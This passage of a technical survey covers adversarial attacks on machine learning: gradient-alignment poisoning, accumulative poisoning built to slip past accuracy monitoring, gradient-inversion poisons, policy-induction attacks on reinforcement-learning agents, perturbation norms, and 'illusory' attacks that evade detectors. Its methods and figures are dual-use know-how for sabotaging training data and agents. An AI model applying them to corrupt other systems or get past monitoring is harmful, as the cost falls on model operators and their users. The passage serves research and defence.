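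The search differentiates through the poisoned images alone and needs only one trained network. MetaPoison, an earlier method, follows the victim's training for a few steps on 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes up to 8,893 passes through the training data, compared with about one for their own method.

### Success rates

To test the attack on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target image and poison class, and trained eight victim models on each poisoned dataset, each from new random weights. They counted the attack as successful only when the victim assigned the attacker's label to the target image. With 1% of the training images poisoned (500 images) and ε = 16/255, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

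They also compared two methods based on feature collision, in which the attacker perturbs training images until a network's internal features for them resemble those of the target. These methods succeeded less than 4% of the time. Feature-collision methods were designed for victims who fine-tune an existing network, whose features hardly change. A victim who trains from scratch learns new features, so the collision disappears. On a six-layer network with ε = 32/255, however, the two methods succeeded 53% and 79% of the time, compared with 86% for gradient alignment.

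A public benchmark with 100 fixed scenarios gave lower figures. Its budget was 8/255, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

| Networks used to craft the poisons | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The four earlier attacks in the benchmark succeeded at most 4% of the time. Poisons made on ResNet-18 transferred fairly well to MobileNet-V2 but poorly to VGG11. Using extra copies of ResNet-18 to craft the poisons did not improve transfer to VGG11, but including VGG11 among the crafting networks did. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can therefore craft poisons using several likely ones.

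On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases, with one victim model trained per case. It used ε = 8/255 and poisoned 0.05% of the images, or roughly 640. Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons on publicly available networks in less than four GPU hours, and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU days.

They also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They poisoned 0.1% of the images and raised ε to 32/255. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. All five runs used the same target, so the results show that the attack can work but are weak evidence of how often it does.

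### Whether the alignment lasts

The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, θ*, but the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues give a theoretical condition under which the attack still works. Suppose that ∇θA changes by at most L for each unit of distance the parameters move, and let φ be the angle between ∇θA and the training gradient g. Then

A(θ − βg) ≤ A(θ) − β‖∇θA‖‖g‖ cos φ + ½Lβ²‖g‖²,

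where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The middle term is the gain from alignment, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. If cos φ is positive and the learning rate is small enough, the attacker's loss must fall. Geiping and colleagues prove that if cos φ also stays above some positive constant from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero.

The result has two gaps. The gradient can be zero while the attacker's loss is still high, and the proof assumes lasting alignment, which is the main thing in doubt. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, the cosine started positive and turned negative, because learning the target's true class raises the attacker's loss. In one trained on poisoned data, the cosine averaged over each pass through the data stayed positive to the end. The perturbations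 thus kept their effect even after training had moved the parameters far from those the attacker had used to compute them.

### Preparing a model to fail on one batch

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset must craft the poisons before training begins. Some systems train continuously, such as recommendation services that update their models on new user feedback. An attacker who can see the current parameters of such a system can compute new perturbations for each batch. However, the operator may be monitoring the model's accuracy and can stop training when it starts to fall.

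*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to evade accuracy monitoring. Over many updates, the attacker makes the model sensitive to a particular trigger batch while keeping its accuracy close to normal. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy drops in a single step, before anyone can react. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the trigger batch takes effect during training, so the attacker does not need to alter any test inputs.

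The same first-order expansion gives the objective. Let J_val be the loss on clean validation data and J_trig the loss on the trigger batch. One step on the trigger changes the validation loss by about −βP(θ), where

P(θ) = ∇θJ_val(θ) · ∇θJ_trig(θ).

In normal training P is positive, because a step that helps on one batch of images usually helps on others. The attacker wants P to be negative. Perturbing only the trigger changes one of the two gradients, but perturbing the earlier batches changes θ, which changes both.

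During this accumulative phase, the attacker perturbs each batch so that its gradient aligns with

∇θJ_batch(θ) + λ∇θP(θ).

The first term is the ordinary gradient on the clean batch, which keeps the model accurate. The second term moves the parameters towards lower P, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker finds the perturbation with 100 steps of PGD on the images, using alignment as the objective.

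Pang and colleagues simulated a data stream with CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 40 passes through the data, then began the accumulative phase, which they stopped if accuracy fell below a set level such as 80%. With ε = 16/255 the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after trigger | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed trigger only | 83.38% | 80.85% | −2.53 |
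| Accumulative phase, fixed perturbed trigger | 81.43% | 77.89% | −3.54 |
| Accumulative phase, trigger updated throughout | 80.02% | 71.10% | −8.92 |
| The same, with higher momentum | 80.17% | 69.08% | −11.09 |

The largest drop depends on a change that a data poisoner could not normally make. Pang and colleagues raised the momentum factor of the victim's optimiser from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase. At 1.1, a gradient's weight grows over time, reaching about 260% of its original value after ten steps, compared with about 35% at 0.9. The drop of 8.92 points better measures what perturbed images can do without control of the optimiser.

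The preparation changes the model. After an accumulative phase, even an unaltered trigger batch lowered accuracy by 3.95 points, whereas it raised the accuracy of an unprepared model by 0.69 points. But the preparation is partly visible, because it lowers accuracy by two or three points before the trigger arrives.

These tests also assume a very well-informed attacker. The algorithm uses the trigger batch from the start of the accumulative phase, so the attacker must know in advance which images will arrive then. The main experiments perturb every image in every batch of the phase. In a separate test with an updated trigger, perturbing only 10% of each batch still caused a single-step drop of 6.23 points, about half the 12.03-point drop from perturbing all of it.

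### The fall from 82.09% to 27.66%

Pang and colleagues report a much larger effect in their best-known result, where one update reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The attacker in that experiment altered model updates, not images, although their introduction presents it as an example of poisoning a stream of data.

The result comes from Pang and colleagues' simulation of federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model. Each client computes an update on its own data and sends it to a server, which sums the updates. Pang and colleagues define their attack as a change to data points in online learning and to clients' updates in federated learning. Their appendix describes the limit in this experiment as a limit on the length of the summed updates. The result therefore has no ε in pixel values and is not comparable with the results at 16/255.

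A client that can send any update, and knows what the others will send, can choose the total by itself. It subtracts their sum from the total it wants and sends the difference. Pang and colleagues treated each of the 100 examples in a batch as a client, so a single attacker alters 1% of the updates. The main restriction on this attacker is clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set length. The next table gives the accuracy after the trigger. For the attack without preparation, it shows the lowest accuracy among the four strengths they tried. For the accumulative phase, it shows the setting that produced the 27.66% result, with 1,000 prepared steps and an unaltered trigger.

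| Greatest ℓ2 length of an update | Altered trigger, no preparation | Unaltered trigger after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.18% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 70.16% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% |

Without clipping, one altered update reduces the model to chance performance, so the attacker gains nothing from preparation. With a clipping limit of 10, preparation helps the attacker greatly, because many short updates can move the parameters to a point where one more ruins the model. Tighter limits weaken both attacks, but Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows normal training.

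### Turning malicious gradients into images

The gap between an 11-point drop and a 54-point drop raises the question of whether training data can ever do as much damage as altered updates. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested this with two kinds of attacker. Both know the current parameters and add malicious contributions to every batch, but one contributes gradients while the other must contribute labeled images.

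The second attacker is far more constrained. The convolutional network has 1.6 million parameters, so a malicious gradient is 1.6 million freely chosen numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, and the network determines what gradient they produce, so there may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants.

Bouaziz and colleagues borrowed a technique from attacks on privacy, in which someone reconstructs a private training image by searching for an image that would produce an observed gradient. At each training step, their attacker computes a malicious gradient from a separate set of clean images, then searches for poison images whose gradients come as close to it as possible. They inverted three known gradient attacks:

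- Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so that the victim's update raises the training loss.
- The orthogonal attack turns the average gradient at right angles to the clean one, which should stop progress.
- "Little is Enough" sends the clean average minus a multiple of the standard deviation of each gradient entry.

When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks reduced the network to about 10% accuracy, which is chance level, with 1% of the contributions malicious. Poisoned images did not reliably do as much damage. With 1% of the data poisoned and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the average gradient without rescaling it, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most, but Little is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs.

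Reversing the gradient with images is hard. For 1% of a batch to outweigh the other 99%, the malicious gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the clean average. A client in federated learning can send such a vector directly, but an attacker limited to images has to find an image that produces it.

When the convolutional network was trained with the Adam optimiser, the image attacks slowed its training but failed to break it. Adam normalises gradients, so an extreme one cannot move the parameters as far. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% after four passes through the data. With 20% poison, its best accuracy was between 61.2% and 62.5%, reached after 17 to 34 passes. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack did break a small vision transformer, another type of image network, that was also trained with Adam, but only at higher levels of contamination.

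Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that a minority of poisoned data can reduce a neural network to chance-level accuracy. By contrast, a network trained on a fixed dataset with error-maximising noise added to 90% of its images still reached 85% accuracy. The main difference is that their attacker sees the parameters and makes new poisons at every training step, which they acknowledge is impractical for now.

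Their main result also sets no perturbation budget, so a poison can be any valid image with any label and need not resemble a real photograph. The attack weakened when they required poisons to stay close to real images. They state this limit as an ℓ1 distance of at most 32/255. Because brightness levels are whole numbers, that limit allows at most 32 of an image's 3,072 values to change at all, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well inverted gradients would work within the ℓ∞ budgets that other poisoning attacks use.

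### Changing what an agent learns from its next observation

An agent that is still learning trains on observations as they arrive, like a model trained on a data stream. An attacker who perturbs an observation may also change the agent's action, and therefore which observations come next.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN during training. Their attacker can alter the game's frames but not its score, and aims to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen.

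A DQN learns from records of single steps. Each record contains a state s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r and the next state s′. The network adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards the learning target

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, b), with the maximum over the actions b.

Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the agent replaces at regular intervals so that the target does not shift at every update. If an attacker perturbs s′, the value of y changes even though the reward is genuine.

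The attacker first trains a separate DQN on its own reward to obtain the policy it wants the victim to learn. It also creates a replica of the victim's network with random initial weights. At each step of the victim's training, the attacker looks up the action that its own policy would take in s′ and uses the replica to compute a perturbation that gives this action the highest Q-value. The victim receives the perturbed frame, and the attacker trains the replica on the same experience. The attacker does not need access to the victim's parameters or exact architecture, but it must know the input format and the reward function, estimate how often the victim replaces Q̂, and alter each frame before the victim sees it.

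### Which way the update goes

Behzadan and Munir argue that perturbing the next state in this way trains the victim to prefer the attacker's action. The learning rule supports this only in part. For the squared error (y − Q(s, a))², one step of size β changes the parameters by

2β (y − Q(s, a)) ∇θQ(s, a).

The next state s′ affects this update only through y, which is a single number, so perturbing s′ can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the update. In effect, the attacker controls how good the agent's latest action appears.

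Making the attacker's action rank highest in s′ does not settle that either. Suppose that Q(s, a) is 1.00, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.99. In the clean next state, "up" has a value of 1.00 and "down" a value of 0.60, so y is 0.99 and the estimate hardly changes. The attacker prefers "down" and could achieve this in two ways:

| Perturbed next state | Value of "up" | Value of "down" | Target y | Effect on Q(s, a) |
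|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Down" raised | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.089 | Rises |
| "Up" lowered | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.594 | Falls |

"Down" ranks first in both cases, but the action that led to this state looks better in one case than in the other. The perturbation also has a more direct effect, because the agent sees the altered frame as its current observation and will probably choose "down". Its stored experience then fills up with the attacker's choices, which Behzadan and Munir acknowledge they rely on. A DQN explores at first by acting at random, and it follows the induced actions more often as random actions become rarer.

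### Results on Pong

Behzadan and Munir used a version of Pong in which the agent saw four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels and could move up, move down or stay still. An undisturbed agent needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games against a simple computer opponent.

They first tested perturbations on copies of the network saved at intervals during training, using 100 recorded observations for each copy. They compared FGSM with JSMA, a saliency method that concentrates its changes on the pixels that most affect the chosen output. JSMA made the network take a randomly chosen target action every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected a second network, although that network had a similar architecture and learned from the same recorded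 games.

In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the opposite of the game score, so it wanted the victim to learn a losing policy. Behzadan and Munir generated the perturbations in this experiment with JSMA. The gradient sign step worked against copies of a learning agent, but they did not use it to direct the agent's training. Their threat model limits the size of each perturbation to ε without naming a norm, so the attack is hard to compare with those that have an explicit ℓ∞ budget.

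The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. Behzadan and Munir show this as a curve but don't give final scores. In a later paper on the same experiment, *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), they say the two agents' rewards diverged after 12 epochs.

The curve doesn't show why the agent lost. It may have learned a losing policy, or it may have learned a reasonable one and lost because the attacker was still perturbing its frames, as happens to policies attacked after training. Testing the trained agent on clean frames would distinguish these explanations. If it still lost, the attack would have changed what it learned, whereas a recovery would suggest that most of the damage came from misleading it at each step.

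## Choosing a norm and judging whether a change can be noticed

A perturbation budget consists of a number, ε, and a norm. The same ε allows very different changes under different norms, and the form of the best step also depends on the norm.

### The best step under each limit

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and let the input have d features. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, a perturbation η raises the loss by g · η.

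With ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, the best perturbation is the FGSM step, η = ε · sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

The constraint ‖η‖₂ ≤ r limits the combined size of the changes to all features. The product g · η equals ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when η has length r and points the same way as g. The best perturbation is therefore η = r · g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by r‖g‖₂. Features with larger gradient entries now change more.

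With ‖η‖₁ ≤ r, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget in any feature, but it gains the most where the gradient entry is largest. The attacker should therefore use the whole budget on that feature. Pixel values have a limited range, so in practice the attacker pushes the best pixel to the end of its range, moves on to the next best, and stops when the budget runs out. An ℓ0 limit leads to a similar attack, but it restricts how many features change rather than how much they change.

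In their Atari experiments, Huang and colleagues set the three budgets to the size of a perturbation that changes every feature by ε. This size is ε in the ℓ∞ norm, ε√d in the ℓ2 norm and εd in the ℓ1 norm. For an input with four features, a gradient of (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbations are:

| Norm | Budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.16 |
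| ℓ2 | 0.2 | (0.17, −0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.19 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |

### Equal ε, unequal power

The Atari agents' input has 28,224 values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the matched budgets are 0.001 for ℓ∞, 0.168 for ℓ2 and 28.2 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore change about 28 values by their full range, while the ℓ∞ attacker can change all 28,224 values by up to 0.001 each.

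Huang and colleagues found that the ℓ1 attacks did the most damage at equal ε. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. The ℓ1 attacks also transferred unusually well. For most games and algorithms, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were nearly as effective as those computed on the victim policy. A fake ball probably misleads any policy that has learned to follow the ball, whatever its weights.

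The ranking is expected because the matched budgets favour ℓ1. Any perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d, and any perturbation within that ℓ2 limit has an ℓ1 norm of at most εd. The ℓ1 region therefore contains the ℓ2 region, which contains the ℓ∞ region. An attacker who could find the best perturbation in each region would do at least as well with the ℓ1 budget as with either of the others.

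Perturbations with the same ε can differ in visibility. A second ball on the screen is much easier to see than a change of 0.001 in every pixel. Huang and colleagues recommend the ℓ1 attack only where the changes are allowed to be noticeable.

### A robustness gain that depended on the norm

Containment also helps check claims of robustness. If one region contains another, a perfect attack on the larger region must reduce the model's accuracy at least as much as any attack on the smaller one. If accuracy is higher under the attack on the larger region, that attack missed some perturbations that cause errors.

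In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The action is the network's choice of class, and a correct choice earns a reward of 1. During training, the network picks a class at random half of the time. A six-layer network trained this way classified 88.50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.74% for the same network after ordinary supervised training.

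Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, the supervised network's accuracy fell to 5.00%, but the network trained by reinforcement learning kept 55.77%. Under ℓ∞ PGD, which takes sign steps, the advantage almost disappeared. The table puts the ℓ∞ results next to those for ℓ2 regions that contain the ℓ∞ ones:

| Budget | Greatest possible ℓ2 length | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
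| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| ℓ2, 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of at most 8/255 per value has an ℓ2 length of at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2.0 could therefore have used any perturbation that the ℓ∞ attack found. If both tests used the same network and images, the network's true accuracy at that ℓ2 budget is at most 15.76%, and the reported 69.05% is higher because the ℓ2 attack missed perturbations within its budget. The supervised results show the same problem on a smaller scale, so the ℓ2 attack was probably weak in general.

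Zou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two norms to gradients that are small and change direction from step to step, and they argue that taking the sign removes the properties that hinder the attack. Small gradients cannot explain the difference, because the ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length before each step. The explanation would have to be the changing directions or the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which the ℓ2 step keeps and the sign step discards.

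Other tests by Zou and colleagues also indicated that the adversarial examples were still there. Examples made on a supervised network reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.29%. A stronger automated attack reduced it to 16.71%, compared with 15.42% for the supervised network. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. The gain was larger when they combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, which left 38.49% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 25.08% for supervised adversarial training.

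### Changes too small to store

Storing a frame in 8 bits removes any change of less than half a brightness level, or about 0.002, so the ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.001 disappears. The matched ℓ1 perturbation remains because it changes a few values by a large amount. An ℓ2 perturbation remains only at the values it changes by more than half a level.

This reasoning assumes that the original values are whole levels. Resizing a frame can produce values between levels, and a shift of 0.001 would then push about a quarter of them across a rounding boundary. Some of the perturbation would remain after rounding, but as scattered jumps of a whole level rather than in the form the attacker computed.

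To deliver a change of 0.001 intact, the attacker needs access to the network's numerical input after the last 8-bit step. Someone with that access may also be able to overwrite the agent's chosen action, which would be a simpler attack. Results for changes this small are therefore better evidence of how sensitive policies are than of what an outsider could do to them.

Poisoners usually release their images as files, so their perturbations must survive storage. Perturbations with a budget of 8/255 do, because they can change pixel values by up to eight whole levels.

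### Poisons under other limits

Most of the error-maximising and error-minimising poisons described earlier used the ℓ∞ norm. If poisoning required that norm, noise limited in other ways should work badly.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses an ℓ2 limit. For each colour channel, the method fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers. It then slides a three-by-three window across the grid and sets each new value to a weighted sum of the other eight values in the window, using different weights for each class. Finally, it discards the random border and scales the noise to a fixed ℓ2 length. The method needs no surrogate model, gradient or other images from the dataset.

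The CIFAR-10 experiments used perturbations of length 1, a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 brightness levels per value. They also tested other poisons at lengths of 1 and 0.5, training a ResNet-18 on each. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data reached 93.62% accuracy.

| Poison | Accuracy, ℓ2 length 1 | Accuracy, ℓ2 length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 14.28% |
| Error-maximising | 16.84% | 25.04% |
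| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 48.07% |
| Class-wise random | 18.45% | 93.76% |

Halving the noise barely weakened the autoregressive poison but made the random poison stop working. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that scaling does not change the rule that links neighbouring pixels, so a filter that detects the rule works on faint as well as strong noise. The same ten sets of weights also poisoned SVHN and STL-10, two other ten-class datasets.

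The form of the step does not have to match the norm of the budget. Steps along the normalised gradient are the natural choice under an ℓ2 limit, but they did not reduce the error enough when making the error-minimising poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore took sign steps and kept the ℓ2 limit.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. For each class, the method tries eight extreme colours at all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. It picks the combination that differs most from the original pixels on average, relative to how much that difference varies between images. The search took about 30 seconds, compared with half an hour for error-minimising noise.

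A ResNet-18 trained on images with one pixel changed reached 15.56% accuracy on clean images, compared with 19.58% for error-minimising noise. The change is tiny in the ℓ0 norm because it alters only three of an image's 3,072 values, but in the ℓ∞ norm it can be as large as 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Changing three pixels lowered accuracy further, to 9.74%, but Wu and colleagues note that the change becomes easier to see as more pixels are altered.

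Some attacks recolour or distort an image instead of adding noise to it. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, tested three such attacks as poisons. The first maps each colour in the image to a new colour, the second also shifts pixels spatially, and the third adds a small perturbation to both. The table shows how often the altered images fooled a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, and how accurate a new ResNet-18 was after training on them:

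| Attack | Fooled a trained network | Accuracy after training on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 94.95% | 86.93% |
| Colour and spatial | 99.97% | 83.37% |
| Colour, spatial and additive | 100.00% | 80.00% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 100 steps | 83.90% | 11.59% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 250 steps | 95.55% | 8.15% |

The first three attacks were excellent at evasion but poor at poisoning. One possible reason is that the PGD attacks were class-targeted, which pushes all images of a class in the same direction. By contrast, a recolouring that suits one image may have little in common with one that suits the next. Changes outside the usual norms can still work as poisons. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists one such method, CUDA, which makes data unlearnable by passing all images of a class through the same randomly generated filter.

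Successful poisons therefore include dense noise, a single bright pixel and a filter. Each gives the images in a class a shared feature that a network learns easily, and this requires no particular norm. The norm matters more for defence. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised accuracy to 83.02% on Wu and colleagues' error-minimising data but left it at 11.08% on the one-pixel data, where the changes lie far outside that budget. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, reached 61.68% on the one-pixel data.

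### What people notice

Researchers limit the size of perturbations mainly to keep people from noticing them, so the norm should match human perception. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an influential paper on evasion attacks, uses the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms but warns that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

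*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures. People can hardly see a slight rotation or shift, but it can produce a large distance in any of these norms. Shifting a picture that has a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the values along the edge from 0 to 1, the greatest possible ℓ∞ distance. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small.

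In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. They also tested the norms on people. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. The experiment used ten kinds of perturbation, including FGSM and PGD noise. Sen and colleagues kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

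If people judged changes by a given norm, every perturbation of a picture should become noticeable at the same size in that norm. The median sizes, measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255, were far apart:

| Picture and norm | One perturbation | Another perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, ℓ1 | FGSM noise: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | PGD noise: 1,049 | Equal change to every value: 4,402 |
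| Cat, ℓ∞ | Small rectangle: 35 | Large rectangle: 12 |

A further test ruled out every pixel norm as an accurate measure of what people notice. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at random positions or around the eyes. When every value changes by the same amount, the two perturbations are equal in every pixel norm. Participants noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 levels and those around the eyes at 37. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of cubed changes, came closest to the human data, but attackers rarely use it. Alternatives such as structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features did not fit the data either.

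The figures also cast doubt on the common assumption that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is imperceptible. Each picture had 268,203 values, so the median participant noticed the FGSM noise on the panda at an average change of about four levels per value. The PGD noise on the macaw became noticeable at a root-mean-square change of about two levels. However, participants could look back at the original photograph, which someone checking a training set usually doesn't have. The study's pictures were also much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

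The difference in picture size also matters for the one-pixel poison. Many participants never noticed a change to the red value of one pixel, even at full strength, but their pictures had 89,401 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024, and the poison may change all three colour values of its pixel.

Some researchers have replaced norms with measures designed around human vision. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses CIEDE2000, a formula for the difference between two colours. People generally cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Because the formula compares only single colours, it does not account for where in the picture a change occurs, and attackers have to add up the differences over all pixels.

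Another measure, LPIPS, compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) adopts it because LPIPS distances correlate well with human judgements of similarity. But the network may have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Dropping the norm bound does not by itself make an attack hard to notice. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) argues that norm-bounded noise is often obvious to people, and that earlier attacks that shift colours are also easy to notice.

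### Evidence that builds up over many inputs

A perturbation that nobody can see in one image may be easy to detect across many images that share it. Suppose a poisoner adds the same pattern of ±8/255 to all 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, and each pixel otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging the images shrinks this variation to 0.25/√5,000, or about 0.0035, but leaves the pattern at about 0.031, roughly nine times as large. Noise that differs from image to image, such as autoregressive noise, does not show up in an average this way.

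The same problem arises over time in attacks on agents, because an agent sees a long sequence of perturbed observations. A budget can apply to each frame, such as ‖ηₜ‖₂ ≤ ε for every time step t, or to the whole episode, such as a limit on the sum of ‖ηₜ‖₂² over all frames. In an episode of 1,000 frames, an episode budget of 1,000ε² lets the attacker perturb every frame by ε, or perturb 100 frames by about 3.2ε and leave the rest unchanged. The attacks that choose when to strike limit the number of perturbed frames, which amounts to an ℓ0 limit over time.

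Both kinds of budget limit how far each observation can be from the true one, but neither requires successive observations to be consistent with each other. An attacker might show a balancing pole leaning slightly left in one frame and slightly right in the next. Each frame could be within the budget, even though no real pole moves that fast.

### Attacks that obey the environment's rules

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, add a limit on the sequence as a whole. Let P be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in an unattacked episode, and let P_ν be the distribution under the attack ν. The attacker minimises the agent's expected return subject to

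KL(P ‖ P_ν) ≤ κ, where KL(P ‖ P_ν) = E[log P(τ) − log P_ν(τ)].

Here τ is a sequence drawn from P, E is the average over such sequences, and κ is a limit chosen by the attacker, which Franzmeyer and colleagues write as ε. The quantity it limits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case, no test of the agent's observations can detect the attack better than guessing, however large the individual perturbations are.

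Their simplest example has one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state:

| True state | Probability | Ordinary attack shows | Illusory attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | State 2 | State 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | State 1 | Either state, half of the time each |

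The ordinary attack lowers the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent sees state 1 in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, so it could detect the change after enough episodes. Under the illusory attack, the agent sees state 1 in one-third of episodes, as it would without an attack. To stay undetected, the attacker has to let the agent see the true state some of the time, which raises the expected return to 1/6.

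In longer episodes, the attacker can begin with a false but plausible observation and then simulate what would follow from it, given the agent's actual actions. The agent sees an episode that obeys the environment's usual rules, while its actions affect a different true state. The attack requires a model of the environment and some randomness in the environment itself. If every episode began in the same state and each action had one possible result, the agent could predict every observation and recognise any false one.

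Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows when the divergence exceeds κ. They compared these illusory attacks with earlier ones on four simulated control tasks, giving every attack the same ℓ2 budget of 0.2 per step. The agent's detector was trained on normal episodes and tuned to raise a false alarm 3% of the time. It caught the earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones.

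Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the earlier attacks did more damage than the illusory attacks when detection was ignored. The illusory attacks scored higher only when damage was counted as zero in every episode the detector flagged. This scoring is reasonable if the agent can switch to a safe fallback in time, but it overstates the value of detection if the harm comes before the alarm.

They also showed videos of two of the tasks to ten people, who had first watched a normal example. The participants reliably recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious. Their responses to illusory attacks and normal videos did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

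## One gradient step compared with many

PGD's many small steps usually raise the attacker's loss further than FGSM's single step, but they take longer. A higher loss also does not always mean a stronger poison or a lower return for an agent.

### When one step is enough

If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, its gradient is the same at every point. Every PGD step then uses the same signs, and with enough steps PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states this linearity assumption for the one-step method and describes an iterative version that does not need it. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for their Atari experiments because it needed little computation, accepting that it might succeed somewhat less often.

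A loss that curves can defeat a single step. Suppose an attacker can raise one feature by up to eight brightness levels, and that raising it by η levels gives the loss

J(η) = 0.2 + 0.8η − 0.1η².

The slope at the clean input is 0.8 per level, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 6.6 after FGSM uses its full budget of eight levels in one step. The actual loss there is 0.2, the same as at the clean input. PGD with steps of one level reaches losses of 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8, then stops at the fourth level because the slope there is zero. With cross-entropy loss, the increase from 0.2 to 1.8 lowers the probability of the correct class from 82% to 17%.

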